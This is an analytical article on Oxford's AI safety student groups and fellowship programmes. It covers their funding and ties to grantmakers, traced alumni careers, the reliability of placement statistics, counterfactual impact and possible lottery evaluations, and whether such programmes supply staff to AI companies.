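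OAISI's answer is to be open about its aims. It tells newcomers that it focuses primarily on catastrophic risks, directs sceptics to collections of common objections with responses, and invites them to discuss any other doubts. This guards against misleading students better than it guards against giving them a narrow view, because those who read the statement know what the group is for but still won't hear much there about the risks it leaves out.

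The order of events is also evidence that donors did not set the agenda. The first group had organised talks and a reading course on risks from advanced AI for months before Open Philanthropy's grant, if the exchange rate correctly indicates when the grant was made. OAISI's organisers inherited the subject from that group. The funder more likely chose people who already agreed with it than changed their minds. The effect on later students could still be much the same, because the groups that receive money are the ones that last.

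FIG's projects have been broader than its funding category suggests. Hammond and Gabriel's project on unequal access to AI agents was more about fairness than catastrophe, and other fellows worked on AI sentience. The organisers evidently had some freedom to choose projects with "capacity building" funding, at least once they had received it.

Grantmakers can also fund work they disagree with. Habryka approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, despite strong doubts about Turner's research direction. Turner had produced more than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially worthwhile to reward work that proved a funder partly wrong. The grant is a good counterexample to the claim that funders want only agreement. But both thought advanced AI was dangerous and disagreed about how to make it safe. Someone who rejected the whole concern would have been much less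 likely to apply.

The funders and organisers also know one another well. Karbing held a Century Fellowship, an early-career award from Open Philanthropy, when the same funder gave AI Safety Hub its start-up money. Suryansh Mehta of FIG later joined Longview Philanthropy, and Erin Robertson of LASR Labs later joined Coefficient Giving. Selva-Radov has worked at Macroscopic Ventures. Former organisers understand what a student group needs and can tell a realistic budget from a careless one. They may also trust people they already know, which would put applicants without those connections at a disadvantage.

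There is no evidence that any of them decided on a grant to a former group. Outsiders could not easily check, because Open Philanthropy's notices are two or three sentences long and don't name the assessor or explain the decision. The Long-Term Future Fund published named managers' reasoning for some grants, but it reported Karbing's grant in a single line of a long list. That fund is now closing. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is launching a Transformative AI Fund, which will have a full-time team and concentrate on technical AI safety and governance, according to a notice published alongside *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*.

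Students who move from these groups to the university's own programmes will find the same funder there. The technical AI governance programme began with Open Philanthropy's money, and Coefficient Giving has since awarded $371,000 to Lin Li and Yarin Gal, who work on machine learning at Oxford, to make language models harder to manipulate (the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*). Open Philanthropy has also funded medical research at the university, including $1,353,450 for work on hepatitis C. The university is in a much stronger position than a student society because it has many other sources of income and its examiners decide who gets a degree. It would lose a programme if the funder lost interest in AI safety, whereas OAISI might lose its office.

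## Where did participants and organisers go, and did the programmes make the difference?

Most former organisers and participants whose later work is public have stayed in AI safety, and several have worked for grantmakers. But people who stay in the field are easier to trace than those who leave, because its employers publish staff profiles and its groups list their members.

### Organisers

Catherine Brewer, who received the 2022 grant for the OxAI Safety Hub, helped organise Oxford's student group while studying philosophy, politics and economics. Brewer then spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to Coefficient Giving's *Catherine Brewer*, they joined the grant's funder in July 2024 and work on AI governance there.

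Nick Marsh, a co-founder of OAISI, took leave from a degree in computer science and philosophy to work with the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Rohan Selva-Radov worked on AI safety investments at the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures while president of OAISI.

Other organisers had relevant experience early. OAISI reports that Arjun Khandelwal, then a first-year undergraduate, had already helped METR develop tests of how well AI models can do AI research. James Lester had become concerned about extreme AI risks in Cambridge's effective altruism community in 2022, and did a research fellowship with a programme called ERA in 2024. If either of them takes a job in AI safety, that will be weak evidence that OAISI led them there.

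### The Labs participants of 2023

Public profiles show that at least four of the 22 people in the 2023 round of Labs have continued in AI safety. The other 18 may have too.

Felix Hofstätter, from the deception team, now works at Apollo Research. LASR Labs lists Hofstätter among its recent supervisors, so at least one participant has come back to supervise newcomers within about three years. Supervising is one of the most useful things an alumnus can do if supervisors are as scarce as the Oxford founders suspected.

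Louis Thomson, from the same team, joined OAISI's committee and completed a master's degree at Oxford. Thomson has since worked on cooperation between AI agents and on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if their goals are bad.

The other two were on Joar Skalse's team, which compared ways of stating goals. Marcus Williams now works at OpenAI, monitoring AI models for deception, according to MATS's *Marcus Williams*. Rohan Subramani founded Aether, an independent group that studies the safety of AI agents, and joined the main funder of Oxford's groups in May 2026 (Coefficient Giving's *Rohan Subramani*). Subramani is on leave from a doctorate in Toronto, and as an undergraduate helped run the effective altruism and AI alignment groups at Columbia University.

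Williams and Subramani also took part in MATS, so two programmes can count each of them as a success. MATS's profile of Williams mentions earlier independent research but not Labs. Adding up the alumni of different programmes would count some people twice, and no single programme should get full credit for the career of someone who attended several.

The programmes also name employers of their alumni without saying how many work at each. The table combines these lists with the people above.

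| Kind of work | People traced | Destinations that LASR Labs or OAISI names |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Williams | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Government institutes | None | UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Act office |
| Research organisations | Hofstätter, Marsh | Apollo Research, Redwood Research, EleutherAI, Geodesic Research |
| Grantmaking | Brewer, Subramani, Selva-Radov | Coefficient Giving |
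| Doctorates | Subramani (on leave) | Universities, not named |
| Outside AI safety | None | None |

The last row is empty because of how people get onto such lists. Some alumni must have gone elsewhere, since even LASR Labs' own figure leaves out one in ten.

### What the programmes claim

LASR Labs tells applicants for its 2027 round that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. A high figure is plausible for a full-time programme that selects people who want such jobs. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* describes the purpose of a £230,010 grant as helping participants get these jobs.

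LASR Labs does not explain how it calculated the 90% figure. "Previous cohorts" might include the 22 unpaid participants of 2023 or only those who came after the move to London, and "gone on to work" might cover only permanent jobs or also a three-month fellowship that has since ended. LASR Labs used the same figure in its advertisement for summer 2026, so the rate has either held steady or not been recalculated. Its advertisement for summer 2025 listed employers but gave no percentage.

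It is also unclear whether the 90% covers all alumni or only those LASR Labs has kept in touch with. Suppose a programme has 80 alumni and knows what 60 of them are doing. If 54 of those 60 work in AI safety, the rate among traced alumni is 90%. But if only half of the other 20 do, the rate for all alumni is 64 out of 80, or 80%. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a programme's emails, so a figure based only on traced alumni is probably too high.

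In its advertisement for the fourth round of ARBOx, OAISI says that alumni have become MATS scholars, LASR participants and doctoral students, and that others are AI safety researchers and engineers at organisations such as Anthropic, EleutherAI and Redwood Research. It gives no numbers, so this could be half the alumni or only a few. A year earlier, when ARBOx had almost no record to cite, OAISI instead cited the careers of people who had taken ARENA.

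*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former teaching assistant, gives the only count: at least four ARBOx alumni had gone on to selective fellowships, two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one in Anthropic's fellows programme. If the first three rounds each had about 20 participants, as the second did, that would be about 7% of participants. The real share is probably higher, because the teaching assistant counted only known cases, and some alumni will have gone straight into jobs or doctorates.

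Neither organisation reports how many of these alumni were Oxford students. Both programmes accept people from anywhere, so their figures can't show how many Oxford students have entered AI safety. Of the four Labs participants traced above, only Thomson was clearly a student at Oxford.

Student groups elsewhere publish similar figures. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026), in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, reported that more than 15 members of their group had found roles in AI safety during an exceptional year. This is more informative than a list of employers because it gives a number for one university's group.

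### Would they have entered the field anyway?

The teaching assistant questioned whether the four fellowships showed that ARBOx had helped, suspecting that all four recipients would have had a very good chance of getting one without it. ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships select for much the same qualities, so someone accepted by one has a good chance with the others. On this view, admission to ARBOx mainly identifies people who were already likely to succeed.

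Participants' histories give this some support. Hofstätter already had a six-month research stipend before joining Labs. Szablewski, who joined LASR Labs in January 2026, had a computer science degree from Cambridge and had presented research the month before. OAISI's advertisement for the 2026 bootcamp lists graduate or professional experience as "a plus". Programmes have good reasons to choose such people, who can do more with two weeks or three months of training, but their backgrounds also make it likely that they would have found another way into the field.

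In a made-up example, a programme admits 20 people, 15 with research experience and 5 who are new to the field.

| Participants | Number | Would enter AI safety without the programme | Enter after the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| New to the field | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 18 |

Of the programme's 20 participants, 18 (90%) went into AI safety. Sixteen (80%) would have done so without it, so the programme added only two people. At LASR Labs' stipend for 2027, the 20 places would cost £300,000, or about £17,000 for each person who entered the field and £150,000 for each of the two the programme added.

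A second programme might take 20 newcomers, two of whom would have entered the field without help. If eight of the 20 enter the field afterwards, the placement rate is only 40%, but the programme has added six people. A funder who compared placement rates would choose the wrong programme. Organisers judged by placement rates would also have a reason to turn newcomers away.

Whether participants would have entered the field anyway matters to the main argument for funding such work, often called the multiplier effect. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of staff at Coefficient Giving, compares spending all your time on useful work with spending a little of it persuading an equally talented friend to do the same work for a whole career. Persuading the friend nearly doubles your lifetime impact. But if the friend had an 80% chance of choosing that career anyway,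 you have added only a fifth of a career on average, and the argument works only if the persuasion took a small share of your own career.

A programme can also help people who would have entered the field anyway, by getting them there sooner. In the same post, Brewer describes finding 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, before university, and becoming interested in AI safety by arguing with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group. Brewer guessed that being around people who already took the subject seriously had sped them up by about six months, and that this led to a summer fellowship. They found a later fellowship at GovAI even more helpful.

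In the example, bringing in the 16 people six months early would add eight years of work in total. The two extra people would add 20 years if each stayed for ten, but only four if each left after two. So the speed-up could be the larger benefit, and a placement rate doesn't measure it. The speed-up would also matter more if there were little time left to make advanced AI safe. One reader of the Coefficient Giving post thought that about half of those starting in the next year might never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replied that people mostly contribute in ways other than research, such as helping others understand the risks.

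Jobs in AI safety are limited, so if an ARBOx graduate gets one, another applicant does not. The field gains only to the extent that the graduate does the job better than the other applicant would have, unless the graduate starts something new, as Subramani did with Aether. A programme could therefore change its participants' careers considerably and still add less to the field than those changes suggest.

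### Skills, confidence or a line on a CV

Lester disagreed with the teaching assistant's account of ARBOx, saying that people find it hard to gain the same confidence and sense of direction by working through the material alone. In an OAISI survey, participants gave an average rating of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills for AI safety. They agreed much less with statements about its value as a signal to employers. Participants with more research experience seemed to find the technical training at least as useful as the others did, but Lester thought too many other factors were involved to conclude much from this.

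These results are good evidence that participants felt they had learned something, but weaker evidence about signalling, because people finishing a two-week course do not yet know how it will affect their applications. Lester acknowledged that such answers can mislead, and said OAISI was following up with participants after six months.

A survey of people further into their careers had more mixed results. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 of its alumni where they worked and how the programme had helped.

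| How MATS helped | Alumni who gave this answer |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from staff | 13 |

Among the MATS alumni who responded, skills ranked first by a small margin, and the next three answers all concern contacts or credentials. Contacts and references should matter more at MATS than at ARBOx, because MATS participants have mentors. MATS considers its results an upper bound on the programme's impact because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

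A former ARENA participant, commenting on the teaching assistant's proposal, listed confidence, friendships, contact with researchers and "the validation of being accepted" as the most valuable things the course had provided. That validation comes from selection itself, so rejection may discourage applicants who could have done good work. A programme that turns away most applicants should count that as a harm.

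### How to measure the added effect

Comparing participants with all rejected applicants would not help. Suppose the first programme above had rejected 180 applicants, and 30% of them entered AI safety. The gap between that and the participants' 90% would suggest an effect of 60 percentage points. The true effect is 10, and the other 50 points arise because the programme picked the strongest applicants.

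A fairer comparison is between people who only just got in and people who only just missed out. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) uses this method on admissions to all 35 public universities in Texas, some of which in effect had cut-offs in admission test scores. Students just above a cut-off were much like those just below it, so admission itself probably caused the later differences between them. The students who narrowly got in were 12 percentage points more likely ever to earn a bachelor's degree than those who narrowly missed out, and eventually earned 8% more.

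A member of ARENA's team had tried something similar with that course's applicants and found that attending made a difference for people on the margin. The team has not published the analysis, and the organiser conceded that the effect might come from having ARENA on a CV. That would help many applicants, but the field gains little if one candidate just looks better than another.

ARBOx could go further and use a lottery, since it has more qualified applicants than places. OAISI could give some places to the strongest applicants as usual, then fill the rest by lottery from among the applicants who were hard to separate. A year or two later, it would ask both those who won a place in the lottery and those who didn't what they were doing.

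The difficulty is the size of the programme. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people, where p is the share who enter the field without the programme and q is the share who enter with it. For a rise from 80% to 90%, that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196. If ARBOx filled 10 places by lottery in each round and held two rounds a year, it would need about ten years. For the newcomers in the second programme, whose rate rose from 10% to 40%, about 29 people in each group would be enough. A popular introductory course could reach that number in a year or so.

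An applicant whom ARBOx rejects may go to ARENA instead, so the lottery would measure how much better ARBOx is than the next option. That result is what a funder needs to know about one course, but it would understate the value of having any such courses at all.

### What surveys show about how people enter

The Coefficient Giving post has the broadest evidence on what draws people into the field. In 2023 the grantmaker surveyed 329 people who were working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, asking them to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, more than any other kind of influence, and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Only seven people (2%) mentioned a Redwood Research bootcamp (two Oxford students attended one in 2022), and six mentioned MATS.

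This suggests that ordinary student groups may matter more than the selective courses whose alumni figures get most of the attention. It doesn't show that the groups are more effective per person, because they had reached many more people by then. Many were also effective altruism groups rather than AI safety groups. According to the post, the grantmaker found some respondents through organisations it funded, these respondents may have had those organisations in mind when they answered, and the results mostly reflect 2020 to 2022.

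A more serious limitation is that the survey covered only people who had entered these fields or seemed likely to, so it would have missed someone who attended a year of talks at Oxford and then became a barrister. It can show that many people in the field had belonged to a student group, but not how many group members went on to enter it. 80,000 Hours is also positive but more cautious, writing in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a university group can greatly increase the number of students who enter AI safety but can easily fall apart without strong organisers.

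If OAISI is right that many capable people in Oxford have not yet come across AI safety, its talks and reading groups probably have a larger effect per person recruited than ARBOx does, even though a much smaller share of their attendees will ever work in the field. They are also the part of its work with no published career outcomes.

People who enter the field may also leave it. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) argues that a placement counts as a success even if the person leaves within six months or spends them unhappy in a badly managed job. It describes someone who arrived at a summer residency in California well connected and almost certain to make a career of AI safety, but quickly burned out and went back towards a more conventional path. The post also cites a recent survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which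 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part, so people with problems may be overrepresented. But even if the true rates were half as high, they would be a good reason to check after a few years how many alumni are still in the field.

### Do the programmes supply staff to AI companies?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think fewer talented people should join the companies building it. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post hoped that recent recruitment would bring these companies few new employees, and called that "a plus not a minus". A similar worry led the founders of Oxford's 2022 group to put reading before research.

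The skills are transferable. Someone who has built GPT-2 from scratch and learned how developers train models on human feedback is more useful to a company's product teams as well as its safety team. Safety work can also help a company sell its models, because customers prefer systems that behave predictably. A respected safety team may reassure regulators and help the company recruit people who would otherwise refuse to work there.

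Some alumni of such programmes go on to make models more capable. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three who had completed the full programme classed their work as AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, though one of them also described the job as alignment. The third helped start companies intended to improve AI safety. The number is small, but it relies on alumni's own descriptions of their work, and those who had moved away from safety may have been less likely to answer.

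The usual reply is that somebody has to make these companies' models safe, and that employees are in the best position to do it. Williams's work is a good example, since a company needs to look for deception in its models before releasing them. Supporters also point out that the companies would hire other people if these programmes didn't exist, perhaps people who cared less about the risks.

If a company would have filled the job anyway, the programme deserves less blame for helping the company, but also less credit for the safety work its graduate does there. The programme's effect is then the difference between what the graduate does and what the person hired instead would have done. That difference could be large if the graduate is willing to report bad news or oppose a release, and close to nothing if both would have done the job the same way.

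In Coefficient Giving's post, the author accepts that efforts to bring people into the field can do harm, for example by misrepresenting important ideas or giving influence to the wrong people. The author, who works for the team that funds many of these programmes, thinks the benefits have been much greater but sets aside most counterarguments. The author still raises a mild version of the objection, arguing that many people now being hired by large safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting programmes to bring in others.

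The objection applies more strongly to some jobs than others. LASR Labs names OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team, which tests whether models could help people cause serious harm, as a destination for its alumni. OAISI describes its alumni at Anthropic and elsewhere as AI safety researchers and engineers, but doesn't name their teams. Neither organisation reports how many of its alumni work at AI companies, or how many of those have since moved from safety to other work.
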